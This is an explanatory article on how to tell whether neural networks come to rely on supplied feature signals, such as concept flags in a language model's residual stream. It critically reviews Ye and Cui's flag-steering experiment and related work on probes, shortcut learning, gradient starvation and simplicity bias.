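# Whether neural networks come to depend on a supplied feature signal, and how that dependence is measured

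## What it means for a network to depend on a supplied feature

A neural network normally has to work out from its raw input any property that helps with its task. For instance, a program that continues texts does better once it has detected that a text is about dogs. Machine-learning researchers call such a property a *feature*. Sometimes they supply a feature directly by training the network with an added *auxiliary signal* that carries it. They know the signal's correct value from labels.

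Suppose a language model, which repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, is given a flag that is reliably up when knowledge of dogs is relevant and down when it isn't. Does the rest of the model use the flag, and does the model stop working out by other means whether dogs are relevant? In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) reported that their model came to rely on such flags and that its older encodings of the same features grew weaker. They had expected the flags to go unused, since a model already trained on a large part of the web has its own ways of registering that a text concerns dogs.

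### What goes on inside a network

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of *layers*. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using *weights*, which are adjusted during training and then stay fixed. The numbers each layer produces, called *activations*, depend on the input. The information the network has computed about a text by a given layer is in that layer's activations, usually spread over many of them.

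Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. Every layer reads these vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back in. The running total is called the *residual stream*. Because layers add to it rather than replace it, what an early layer writes can remain available to all later layers unless one in between cancels it. In Ye and Cui's model, the vector has 3,072 entries, and the flags use 16 of them. The rest leave plenty of room for a second copy of "this is about dogs" outside the flag. Such a copy is called a *redundant encoding*.

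Training changes the weights to reduce the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on examples with known answers. For a language model, the loss is large when the model gave the actual next word a low probability. *Gradient descent* lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight w, the training program computes ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the loss L would grow if w grew, and replaces w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. This rule has no separate term for features or copies, so a later layer comes to read the flag if reading it lowers the loss, and an older encoding likewise survives or fades depending on how it affects the loss.

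Researchers can also add a second penalty, an *auxiliary loss*. If u is the activation of the flag and t is the value it should have, the simplest version is

total loss = task loss + λ·(u − t)²

where λ sets how much the second term counts. The added term rewards the network for putting the right value in u. It has no component for what later layers do with u afterwards, which is why the question of use stays open even when the flag is perfectly accurate.

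Researchers mostly use three tools to look inside a trained network. A *probe* is a small separate classifier trained to predict the feature from stored activations, while the network's own weights stay frozen. If the probe predicts well, the feature can be read from the activations. *Ablation* removes a unit's information by setting the unit to zero, to its average, or to its value on some other input, and then letting the rest of the network run. *Clamping* fixes the unit at a chosen value, for example by keeping the dog flag on throughout a text about tax law. Ablation can accidentally be the same as clamping. In Ye and Cui's set-up, the target for an irrelevant feature is zero, so zeroing the dog flag on a text about dogs falsely signals "no dogs" instead of removing the information.

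### Three ways to supply a feature

The feature can be supplied as an extra input. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put a document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text during training. The network never computes the domain itself, so at test time someone must supply it or run the model without it.

*Label injection* supplies the feature deeper in the network. During training, the training program overwrites some activations with the true label, so later layers learn from a signal that is always correct. New data has no labels, so at test time either an outside labeller must keep writing them into those activations or the network's own predictions, which are sometimes wrong, must replace them.

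*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a closely related arrangement. Its networks first predict concepts that people have named, such as a bone spur in a knee X-ray, and then predict the diagnosis from those concepts alone. In one variant, the second half trains on the true concepts but receives predicted ones at test time. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) lists this mismatch among the variant's drawbacks. The mismatch had little visible effect in the original experiments. On knee X-rays, the error was 0.435 for this variant and 0.418 for a version whose second half trained on predicted concepts, a difference within the spread between runs. On bird species, the errors were 24.0% and 24.3%, respectively.

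Finally, an auxiliary loss can train an *internal unit to match the labels*. The network then computes the feature itself in both training and testing, so nothing has to be supplied after training. Ye and Cui combined the two internal methods by first injecting labels and then training the model to write the flags unaided.

How much a network can stop computing depends on where the supplied feature comes from. If it arrives as an extra input, the network can stop computing the feature entirely, as long as the input keeps coming. If an internal unit supplies it, an earlier part of the network still has to recognise dogs to set the flag, so the network can lose only the duplicate encodings that later layers might have used instead of the flag.

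### Four claims that are easy to run together

"The network depends on the signal" can stand for any of these:

- The signal is present. The flag carries the feature, and a probe or a glance at the numbers finds it there.
- Later layers use it. Change the flag, leave everything else as it was, and the output changes.
- Later layers have no working alternative. Without the flag, the network does about as badly as it would without the feature.
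- The alternatives have eroded. Encodings that the network held elsewhere before the signal arrived have become weaker.

Finding a feature in a network's activations is a poor guide to whether the network uses it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count simple shapes and then compared probes with *activation patching*, which copies activations from a run on one image into a run on another. In the last layers, probes recovered the count from activations at the shapes' positions more than 90% of the time, yet swapping those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but swapping the activations flipped the answer from one to two. This was one small network tested on synthetic images, but the mismatch also appears in larger models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning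 through Multimodal Training* (2026) examines a direction in the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, that has a very strong effect on the output. That direction indicated which of two tasks the model was facing only 54% of the time, while randomly chosen directions averaged 82.5%.

Testing whether a network uses a feature requires intervening on that feature. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) define reliance on a visual cue as the drop in the network's score for its chosen answer when they remove the cue from the image. By this definition, a network can rely heavily on a cue even if removing it doesn't change the answer.

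The remaining claims are harder to tell apart, so here is an example with invented numbers. The network must choose between two continuations of a text, one suitable if the text is about dogs and one if it isn't, so guessing scores 50%. Before the flag was added, a probe could read the feature from the network's activations with 90% accuracy. "Removed" means that the flag carries no information, and "falsified" means that it is always wrong.

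| Network | Task accuracy, signal intact | Signal removed | Signal falsified | Probe accuracy on everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 92% | 92% | 90% |
| B | 92% | 89% | 45% | 90% |
| C | 92% | 50% | 8% | 90% |
| D | 92% | 50% | 8% | 60% |
| E | 92% | 80% | 25% | 70% |

Network A carries an accurate flag for a feature, but the flag has no effect on its output. Network B uses its flag, and a false flag greatly harms its performance, but when the flag is turned off, B's own encoding of the feature replaces it almost completely. Someone who had tested B only by steering it with false flags would probably conclude, wrongly, that it had no backup.

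C is unusual because a probe can still find the feature, yet the network can only guess without the flag. The layers that need the feature therefore cannot use the surviving copy. D behaves exactly like C, and only the probe shows that most of its copy is gone. E has lost part of its old encoding but still manages with the rest, so an encoding can erode and still be a working alternative to the flag.

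The 60% for network D counts as erosion only because the earlier measurement was 90%. A network that had the flag from the start of training might show the same 60% without having lost any ability. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports a similar result. Models trained with metadata inferred the hidden properties of a text from short prompts less accurately than models trained without it. This comparison shows a weaker ability, but it doesn't show that an existing ability decayed.

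Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, compared how well features could be read from a network's activations before and after training. They trained image classifiers on pictures in which colour and shape predicted the label equally well. After training, colour was almost perfectly readable and shape much less so. In two layers of one network, shape was less readable than it had been before training. Both features were part of the pictures, though, rather than signals someone had added, so the study is related to the dog-flag question but doesn't answer it.

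### Shortcuts, and signals that somebody wants the network to use

Researchers mostly study unwanted dependence under the name *shortcut learning*. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. A common example is Waterbirds, a dataset of pictures of birds pasted onto landscapes. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in 95% of the training pictures the background matches the bird. A network can therefore classify most of those pictures correctly from the background alone.

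Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a standard image classifier on these pictures and found that it scored 73.8% on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. When they replaced the background with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%. Training on pictures in which the background always matched the bird gave a wider gap, 38.4% against 94%. The classifier behaves like network B, because the cue pulls its answers the wrong way but it can recognise the birds well once the cue is gone. It had already been trained on a large general image collection, so it presumably started with much of what it needed to recognise birds, just as a language model has some grasp of dogs before it is given the dog flag.

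*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a stricter definition, which splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries no such information. A predictor that relies on the spurious part has learned a shortcut. Read literally, this definition excludes Waterbirds, because the bird alone determines the label and the background adds nothing. A dog flag is redundant in the same way, because the text already determines whether dogs are relevant. The looser definition, based on how the network behaves when conditions change, suits supplied signals better.

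A supervised signal also differs from the water behind a bird in a photo because someone supplies it deliberately. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one depends on who is judging, and the designer of a flag may well intend the network to follow it. Koh and colleagues wanted a radiologist to be able to correct a mistaken "bone spur" and see the diagnosis change. They point out that if a network predicts concepts only as an auxiliary task, correcting a concept doesn't change the diagnosis, which makes the network useless for their purpose. Gao and colleagues wanted to avoid dependence, because most people who prompt a language model will not type a web domain first. Models trained only with the domain got worse without it, so they ran the last 10% of training on text without the domain.

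## An experiment that wrote concept flags into a language model

People who want to control what a language model writes about usually search its activations for a direction that corresponds to a concept, such as dogs, then push the activations along that direction while the model runs. The search is difficult and can only find whatever encoding the model happened to learn. In a preprint posted in February 2026, Ye and Cui avoided the search by choosing a few entries of the residual stream themselves and training the model to use them to mark which concepts its text called for.

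### Sixteen entries for five features

Ye and Cui used Phi-3-Mini, which has 3.8 billion weights and 32 layers. Each layer adds to the residual stream twice, first after a step that gathers information from other tokens and again after a step that works on each token separately. That gives 64 points where the stream can be read or overwritten. They chose five features (dogs, cats, animals, food and programming) and reserved one to four neighbouring entries of the stream for each, 16 entries in total at each of the 64 points. They added no weights and did not change how the layers work, so the model could have kept using only the other 3,056 entries.

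Three other language models, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and GPT-5-mini, wrote the 50,000 training texts, which total about 100 million tokens. Each writing prompt combined a topic, randomly chosen style instructions (such as including spelling errors) and a random subset of the five features. The text had to require knowledge of those features but didn't have to name them, so a passage about the world's most popular domestic pet could count as a dog text without containing the word "dog".

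Ye and Cui then labeled each text with the features in its writing prompt. This takes little work, but it makes the labels rough, because they reflect what the prompt requested and the paper describes no check on the resulting text. A text without the dogs label could still mention a dog. Because the subsets were random, a text might also have the dogs label but not the animals label, and Ye and Cui don't mention correcting for this. Rough labels could be one reason a probe on the original model recovered the dogs label only 70.2% of the time.

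### First supplying the labels, then asking for them

The first of the two training stages was label injection. For 5,000 steps, the training program overwrote the 16 entries with the correct values at every layer, and the next-token loss was the only loss.

In the second stage the overwriting stopped, and Ye and Cui added an auxiliary loss that they call the *position loss*:

L_position = (1/K) · Σₖ (1/|D_F|) · Σ_d (h_{k,d} − ĥ_{k,d})²

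Here K is the number of layers, and the inner sum runs over D_F, the set of 16 reserved entries. Entry d at layer k has the value h_{k,d}, and its target ĥ_{k,d} is a fixed positive number if the feature is active and zero if it isn't. The position loss is therefore the average squared error of the flags. If the target for an active flag is 1, a dog flag that should be on but is at 0.8 adds 0.04 to the inner sum, and a cat flag that should be off but is at 0.3 adds 0.09.

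The training program added this to the next-token loss with a coefficient, λ_t, that grew during training. The position loss counted only the assistant's tokens in a conversation. All 3.8 billion weights were trainable in both stages.

Ye and Cui's description leaves the strength of this signal unclear. They give no values for λ_t. Their main text averages the errors over layers and entries, but a fuller version of the formula in the appendix sums them, which makes the loss 512 times larger for the same flags. They set the target for an active flag to match "typical norm sizes per layer". If "norm" means the length of the whole vector, an active flag was about 55 times as large as a typical entry, and later layers could easily detect it. If it means the size of a single entry, the flag was no larger than the entries around it.

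The model learned to write the flags. The position loss stayed flat while the training program supplied the labels, then fell sharply once the second stage began. The flags were reliable from layer 5 onwards. In the first few layers the loss levelled off at a higher value, presumably because those layers didn't yet represent the topic of the text. When the model read "Where should I take my dog hiking?", the animals and dogs flags at layer 10 rose at the dog-related words, and the others stayed near zero. The flags also came on during the user's words, which the position loss had never covered. Ye and Cui illustrate these results with plots and examples but don't report how often the flags were right.

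The first stage greatly affects what this experiment can show about training. In discussing why the method works, Ye and Cui write that they have "done nothing but reward writing correct flags". This is hard to reconcile with their description of the two stages as "first build dependence, then transfer responsibility". For 5,000 steps before Ye and Cui added the position loss, later layers received accurate labels, and the next-token loss rewarded any weight change that put those labels to use, though nothing forced the model to do so. They report no run without the first stage, so the experiment doesn't show whether a loss on the flags alone would have been enough.

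The reward for using the flags in the first stage was probably larger than it looks, because each label applied to a whole text. Suppose a text opens with a family moving house and first mentions their dog in the third paragraph. If the training program injected the same labels that the position loss later used, the dogs flag was on from the start. Nothing in the opening sentence indicates that a dog is coming, so the model's own encodings couldn't have contained that information yet. Ye and Cui treat the flag as a second copy of something the model already computes, but in the first stage it also carried information about the rest of the text. That information would help the model predict the text, however well it recognises dogs by itself. It was no longer available in the second stage, when the model had to set the flags from what it had read so far.

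### Steering the model with false flags

To test whether the model used the flags, Ye and Cui clamped them to chosen values at every layer and let the model answer. They show four answers to each of two prompts.

| Prompt | Flags forced on | Flags forced off | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell me a funny story! | none | none | An inventor builds a device that translates the language of birds |
| | animals, dogs | none | A dog called Rover hides all the dog toys |
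| | animals | dogs | A wise old owl tells a tale about a squirrel |
| | programming, animals, dogs | none | A dog called Barkley writes a program to automate his walks |
| What's your favorite animal? | none | none | Dogs |
| | food | animals | Cooking |
| | programming | animals | Recursion, a programming technique |
| | animals, dogs | none | Dogs |

The answers about cooking and recursion are the most convincing. A dog is a common enough character in a funny story that Rover might have turned up anyway, but a model asked for its favourite animal doesn't normally choose recursion. If later layers had ignored the flags, this answer would be very hard to explain. (The last row is no evidence either way, since the model had already picked dogs without any help.)

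Still, the evidence is eight examples that the authors selected. They call the control "near-total" but give no success rate, and they don't compare clamping with other ways of steering. Every example with a flag forced off also has another flag forced on, so the programming flag alone could have produced the recursion answer, without any effect from forcing the animals flag off. Switching off only the animals flag on a prompt about animals would have been more informative, and setting a flag to a neutral value that signals neither "animals" nor "no animals" would have been better still.

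Clamping also repeats what the training program did in the first stage, when it wrote values into the 16 entries at every layer and the model learned to continue the text accordingly. The stories therefore show that the model kept this skill through the second stage, when it was setting its own flags. They also show that the skill extends to flags that clash with the prompt, which the first stage wasn't designed to teach.

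Ye and Cui also say that clamping works because the model already depends on the flags when it writes normally. They may well be right, since a flag that the model sets itself is in the same place as a clamped one and has roughly the same value, so later layers that respond to one should respond to the other. But the experiment doesn't measure how much the model depends on its own flags. That would require disturbing them on ordinary texts and measuring how much worse the next-token predictions became.

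They also say that successful steering implies the model has no backup, but network B in the previous section followed false flags even though it had a backup. The programming flag may be a real example of this. It made the model answer a question about animals by talking about recursion, yet a probe without access to any of the flags still identified programming texts with 93.2% accuracy.

### What the probes found outside the flags

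In addition to steering the model, Ye and Cui looked for the old encodings with linear probes, which predict a label from a weighted sum of activations. They averaged the layer 10 activations over all the tokens of the assistant's answer and trained one probe per feature. The probes used all 3,072 entries in the original model, but only the 3,056 entries outside the flags in the fine-tuned model. Finance, which had no flag, served as the control.

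The first three columns of numbers below are theirs, and the other two follow by arithmetic.

| Feature | Original model | Fine-tuned model, flags withheld | Drop in points | Drop beyond that of finance | Above-chance accuracy remaining, if chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 70.2% | 59.9% | 10.3 | 8.7 | 49% |
| Cats | 77.8% | 59.7% | 18.1 | 16.5 | 35% |
| Animals | 82.0% | 72.2% | 9.8 | 8.2 | 69% |
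| Food | 84.0% | 74.6% | 9.4 | 7.8 | 72% |
| Programming | 97.5% | 93.2% | 4.3 | 2.7 | 91% |
| Average of the five | 82.3% | 71.9% | 10.4 | 8.8 | 68% |
| Finance (control) | 87.0% | 85.4% | 1.6 | – | 96% |

All five features became harder to read outside the flags, and the drop for each was larger than the drop for finance. If the finance drop is a fair estimate of what any fine-tuning would cause, about 8.8 points of the average drop can be attributed to the flags.

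Whether that drop is large depends on how well a probe could do by guessing, which Ye and Cui don't state. If each label was on in half of the texts, guessing would score 50%. The average probe would then have gone from 32.3 points above chance to 21.9, keeping about 68% of its above-chance accuracy. The cats probe would have kept only 35% and the programming probe 91%. But if 59% of the texts lacked the dogs label, a probe that always predicted "no dogs" would score 59%, and the fine-tuned model's 59.9% would mean that almost nothing was left. The table is therefore compatible with either mild or nearly complete erosion of the dogs encoding.

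The control is also weaker than it seems. It accounts for the general degradation from fine-tuning but not for the effect of these particular texts, in which dogs, cats and food came up repeatedly in random combinations. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens of such text could change how a model encodes dogs even without flags, and the change could go in either direction. If the texts alone would have sharpened the encoding, the flags did more than 8.8 points of damage. The paper doesn't include the obvious comparison, a model fine-tuned on the same texts without flags.

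Ye and Cui describe their comparison as "deliberately unfair", since the original model's probes get all 3,072 entries while the fine-tuned model's probes get all but the 16 best, which hold the flags. The unfairness favors the result they were looking for, because it makes a drop easier to find. The bias is probably small, since losing 16 ordinary entries shouldn't matter much to a probe on the original model, and the flags had to be withheld anyway. Probing the same 3,056 entries in both models would have removed the doubt.

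An encoding that had moved from layer 10 to layer 15 would also look like erosion in this table. So might one that had become concentrated in a few tokens, since averaging over a long answer dilutes it, or one that a weighted sum can no longer detect. According to the paper, the information "migrates" to the flags. The probes support the claim that the encoding weakened outside the flags, and the plots of active flags support the claim that the flags came to carry the information, but neither result shows that one change caused the other.

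The table has no error bars. If each probe had been tested on 1,000 texts, a number assumed here for illustration, the standard error on the gap between each drop and finance's would be roughly two to three points. The 2.7-point gap for programming could then easily be noise, while the other four gaps would be harder to dismiss. This estimate covers only chance variation in which texts were tested. A second training run with a different random order might produce quite different drops, and Ye and Cui report no repeated runs.

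The paper says that gradient descent eliminates the old encodings "gradually" and that the model has only begun to erode them, but it reports only one measurement before training and one after. The encodings might have been fading steadily, in which case longer training would eliminate them, or they might have dropped during the first stage and stayed level since. A probe at the end of the first stage would have helped distinguish these possibilities and shown which stage eroded the encodings.

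### Is shortage of room the reason?

Ye and Cui attribute the fading of second copies to limited space in the residual stream. The stream has a fixed number of entries, and an entry that holds a spare copy of "dogs" can't be used for anything else, so the next-token loss favours removing the copy.

A supporting test measured how reserving entries for flags affected the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing between, so lower is better. On a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, reserving 16 entries, as in the main experiment, raised perplexity only slightly, from 11.04 to 11.16. Perplexity was 12.04 with 64 reserved entries and 12.22 with 128.

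These numbers fit the explanation less well than they first appear to. Going from 16 to 64 reserved entries made the model worse by 0.88, but going from 64 to 128 made it worse by only 0.18, even though that step added more entries. If room were scarce, each added entry should do at least as much harm as the one before, since the model would give up its least useful entries first. Other things may have changed along with the number of entries. Ye and Cui don't say whether the wider sets held more features, which would have given the model more to learn, or whether the model with no reserved entries had also trained on the synthetic texts. Training on invented dialogues can by itself make a model slightly worse on Wikipedia text.

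Even a clean curve of performance against the number of reserved entries would show only that those entries are valuable, not that the model erased its old dog encoding to free some. An old encoding could also fade in a network with space to spare, because the flag already supplies the same information and keeping the encoding no longer lowers the next-token loss. If lack of space is the reason, unlike in this second explanation, reserving more entries should cause more erosion. Ye and Cui could have tested this, since they trained models with 64 and 128 reserved entries, but they report only perplexity for those models and no probe results.

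A little evidence from elsewhere suggests that supervising a model's internals needn't make its activations more compact. *ORION* (2026) compares a transformer trained with direct supervision of its internal state with one trained without it. The prediction, recorded before the experiment, was that supervision would reduce the number of dimensions the relevant activations occupied. By most measures the opposite happened. For example, the number of dimensions needed to cover 90% of the variation in the final layer rose from 19 to 26, although one estimator fell from 12.2 to 10.1. This was a single training run in a different setting, with no concept flags and no search for second copies. It is therefore evidence against a general rule that supervision makes activations more compact, but little evidence about how Phi-3-Mini represents dogs.

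Much of the original result holds despite these objections. The recursion answer and others like it are solid evidence that later layers can read the flags and act on them. The probe drops are reasonable evidence that most of the five features became harder to read at layer 10, by more than ordinary fine-tuning would explain. Of the invented networks in the previous section, the model is certainly not like A, whose flag had no effect. If the drops are real, it resembles either D, which could only guess without its flag, or E, which could still do the task. Distinguishing between these two requires measuring task performance with the flag's information removed.

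Ye and Cui predict that any training signal that reliably provides a feature at a fixed location will have the same effect, however someone implements it. The evidence for this so far comes from one model, five features and one two-stage recipe. Nobody appears to have published a replication or a reply.

### Anchoring a concept to a chosen direction

Other researchers have also tried to decide in advance where a network will store a concept. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* lists networks that predate language models with flags, in which an added loss tied an attribute to a particular dimension or pulled each class of image towards a fixed point. The most similar study to the flag experiment is *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025), which is on a far smaller scale but includes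 the kind of removal test that the flag experiment lacks.

Fraser and Wielopolski used autoencoders, which compress an input into a few numbers and then rebuild the input from them. The inputs were colours, and the compressed version was a vector of four or five entries, scaled to length 1. To place red along the first entry, they added the loss 1 − ẑ·v̂, where ẑ is the compressed vector and v̂ is the chosen direction. The loss is zero when the two line up and grows as they diverge. They applied it only to the examples labelled red, about 83 of the 96,064 training examples.

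After training, the researchers subtracted each vector's component along the red direction. The error on red rose from 0 to 0.28. They had calculated that it would be 0.25 if the network lost red altogether and produced a medium grey, so very little usable information about red can have remained elsewhere. Lime and purple were unaffected.

Permanently zeroing the weights that write and read the red entry worked less well, because it damaged cyan as well as red. The error was 0.33 on red and 0.34 on cyan. Training had not kept other colours out of the red entry, and the network had stored cyan there too. Fraser and Wielopolski then added a loss that pushed all colours out of the entry early in training, before the anchor drew red back in. After this change, zeroing the weights raised the error on red to 0.34 and left cyan at 0. These figures describe one selected network from each set of 60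 training runs. Across the 60 runs, zeroing weights confined the damage to red less consistently than subtracting the direction did.

Cyan's behaviour highlights a useful property of the position loss. The loss puts the right information into the reserved entries and also keeps unrelated information out, because its target is zero whenever a feature is absent. Ye and Cui's method needs a label on every text to do this, whereas a colour anchor needs labels on fewer than one in a thousand examples.

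The comparison is limited because a vector of four or five entries has hardly any room for a second copy of red, while a transformer has plenty. Fraser and Wielopolski say that a transformer might bypass the anchor by carrying the concept elsewhere in the residual stream. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, their summary for a wider audience, adds that the model can also recover the concept by attending to the word "red" earlier in the input. Gradient routing, a related method that restricts which weights each training example can change, is also meant to keep a concept in one place.

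Concept supervision has also been used in language models in other ways. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learns a direction for each labelled concept during training. Its developers steer the text by adding that direction to the activations, with a strength adjusted for each concept. Because training fixes the direction, they don't have to estimate it afterwards. Like the completions about Rover and Barkley, this shows that a supervised direction can influence the output, but it doesn't show what the model could do without that direction.

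Fraser has begun testing anchors in transformers. His progress reports for *Concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*, on the crowdfunding site Manifund, cover six experiments with a small model that completes equations such as "red + blue = purple". He wrote down the method and hypotheses for each before running it. The model placed red where he wanted it and mixed colours about as accurately as before. When he left out the loss that keeps other colours away, the whole range of colours drifted towards the anchor with red. He had not yet tested whether removing the anchored direction stops the model from solving equations that involve red.

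## Why training favours the most reliable source of a feature

Ye and Cui explain their result by saying that the network has limited room, so a second copy of "dogs" wastes space once the flag supplies it. But the way gradient descent divides work between two sources of the same feature suggests other explanations too. It also gives us reason to doubt that a new source should displace an old one at all. A toy model with two weights can show both points.

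### Two sources and one shared error

Suppose a network must output a feature f, which is +1 on half of its examples and −1 on the rest. Two sources carry f exactly, but with different strengths. The strong source delivers 3f and the weak source delivers f. The output is their weighted sum, w₁·3f + w₂·f, so the part of the answer that is still missing is

e = 1 − 3w₁ − w₂

and the loss is ½e². Gradient descent moves each weight by a small multiple of −∂L/∂w, which is 3e for w₁ and e for w₂. If both weights start at zero, w₁ is therefore three times w₂ throughout training. Each unit of w₁ also adds three times as much to the output, so the strong source always contributes nine times as much as the weak one. Training stops when e reaches zero, at w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1. The strong source then provides 90% of the output and the weak source 10%.

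Real networks have more than one layer, and this makes the split more lopsided. Let each path multiply its source first by a weight a and then by a weight b, and call the product ab the path weight. The gradient step for a is now proportional to b, and the step for b is proportional to a, so a path that has grown also grows faster. If all four weights start at 0.1, both path weights start at 0.01 and follow

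dp₁/dt = 6·e·p₁ and dp₂/dt = 2·e·p₂

This is compound growth, at three times the rate for the strong source. By the time the weak path weight has grown by a factor g, the strong one has grown by g³. Training stops when the contributions add up to 1:

3 · 0.01 · g³ + 0.01 · g = 1

The solution is g ≈ 3.18. The strong path contributes about 0.97 and the weak path 0.03.

The two paths affect each other only through the error e, which both learn from. The strong path reduces this error to near zero before the weak path has learned much. Smaller starting weights give the strong path more time to outgrow the weak one. If each of the four weights starts at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the split is 99.85 to 0.15.

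Theorists call this a race between pathways. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) developed the idea in *The Neural Race Reduction* for networks without nonlinear steps. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) analyses when one pathway finishes learning before the other begins, so that a single pathway fits all the data. In its two-pathway network, this is more likely the more unbalanced the faster pathway's starting weights are relative to the slower pathway's.

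*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) uses a more general form of the equations above to study two paths that receive the same input. Neither path had a stronger source, so any advantage had to come from its training history. When the researchers stopped one path from learning for the first 15 passes through the data, the other path learned more of the feature, and this effect grew as they increased the depth from 2 layers to 13. The same interruption at pass 100 had almost no effect.

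### Starvation in trained networks

The toy model uses squared error, but the same thing happens with *cross-entropy*, the loss that classifiers and language models usually train on. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability p given to the right answer, and each example pushes the output with a strength proportional to 1 − p. Once one feature has brought p to 0.99, that push is only 1% of its maximum, so the network learns little from the example's other features.

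*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) used the term *gradient starvation* for the way a common feature slows the learning of a rarer one. In its example, one feature was always present and the other appeared in only some of the inputs.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to features of different strengths. It analyses a network so wide that its weights hardly move during training, so its output can be treated as a linear function of the weights. It proves that when two features are slightly coupled, strengthening the stronger one lowers the network's final response to the weaker one.

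Their simplest demonstration used points on a plane and a network with 500 hidden units. When the two classes interlocked, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes. Now the network used only the horizontal coordinate, even though the resulting boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser didn't change this.

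Pezeshki and colleagues also trained networks on coloured handwritten digits. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The colour matched the label in 90% of one training set and 80% of another, but in only 10% of the test images. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits. The score rose to 68.4% when they replaced weight decay with a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming so confident that the error vanishes.

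That comparison is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a digit's shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time, while its colour predicted it about 85% of the time. A statistically ideal classifier trained on these images would follow colour whenever colour and shape disagreed, and would score about 10% on the test. The ordinary network could therefore score low without any peculiarity of gradient descent. The researchers also acknowledge that they used test performance to choose the settings for every method.

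In a follow-up test with images that showed only colour, the ordinary network and the one with the output penalty both scored 9.4%, so both had learned to follow colour. The penalty had allowed the second network to learn shapes as well. When the task was to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, a version of the same penalty raised accuracy on blond men from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell by about three points. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures.

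Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate starvation with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can predict every move in the book by following the arrows, so training does not push it to learn chess. A supplied feature signal is much like the arrows. Ye and Cui, however, supplied their signal to a network that had already learned its task, and this difference matters below.

### A simple feature can beat a reliable one

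Two equally strong and reliable features can differ in how much computation they need. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets to isolate this difference. Each example was a list of numbers, and each number could predict the label perfectly by itself. One number needed only a single threshold to separate the two classes, but on the others the classes alternated in five bands, so the network needed several thresholds.

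The researchers tested which numbers a trained network used by shuffling some of them between examples, which breaks their link to the label. Shuffling the simple number reduced performance to chance. Shuffling all the complex numbers together had no effect, even in a dataset with 249 complex numbers and one simple one. The networks were able to learn the complex numbers, since they reached 100% accuracy when trained without the simple one.

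The same thing happened with pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photo of a car or truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photos alone.

Shah and colleagues then made the simple number less reliable, so that it predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each complex number, now with seven bands, still predicted it perfectly. The networks relied on the simple number anyway and reached about 95% accuracy on new data. Shuffling the simple number reduced their accuracy to chance. The researchers tried many combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, and none changed this outcome.

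Training doesn't always favour the most reliable source. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off between a feature's *predictivity*, which is how often it agrees with the label, and its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

The researchers varied a feature's reliability and its availability separately. Each example contained a core feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that agreed at most 90% of the time. The researchers made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger number before mixing both features into a 100-entry vector. They then measured how far a trained network's answers followed the shortcut rather than the core feature, and subtracted the same measure for the statistically ideal classifier. The result, called *shortcut bias*, lies between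 −1 and 1.

Networks relied too much on the shortcut when it was amplified 64 times relative to the core feature, even if it agreed with the label only 85% of the time. The bias reached 0.53 in one example and grew with the number of layers. In an image test, the features were the colours of a circle and a square. A standard image network relied too much on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour predicted the label less reliably.

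Linear models, by contrast, showed little bias. The toy model is also linear, but it divides the work 90 to 10 because its data are different. Both of its sources are exact, so countless pairs of weights solve the task equally well, and the result depends on the starting point. In Hermann and colleagues' datasets, each feature has its own errors, so one combination is better than all others. A linear model trained for long enough finds that combination, whatever the features' strengths, while networks with nonlinear steps deviate from it.

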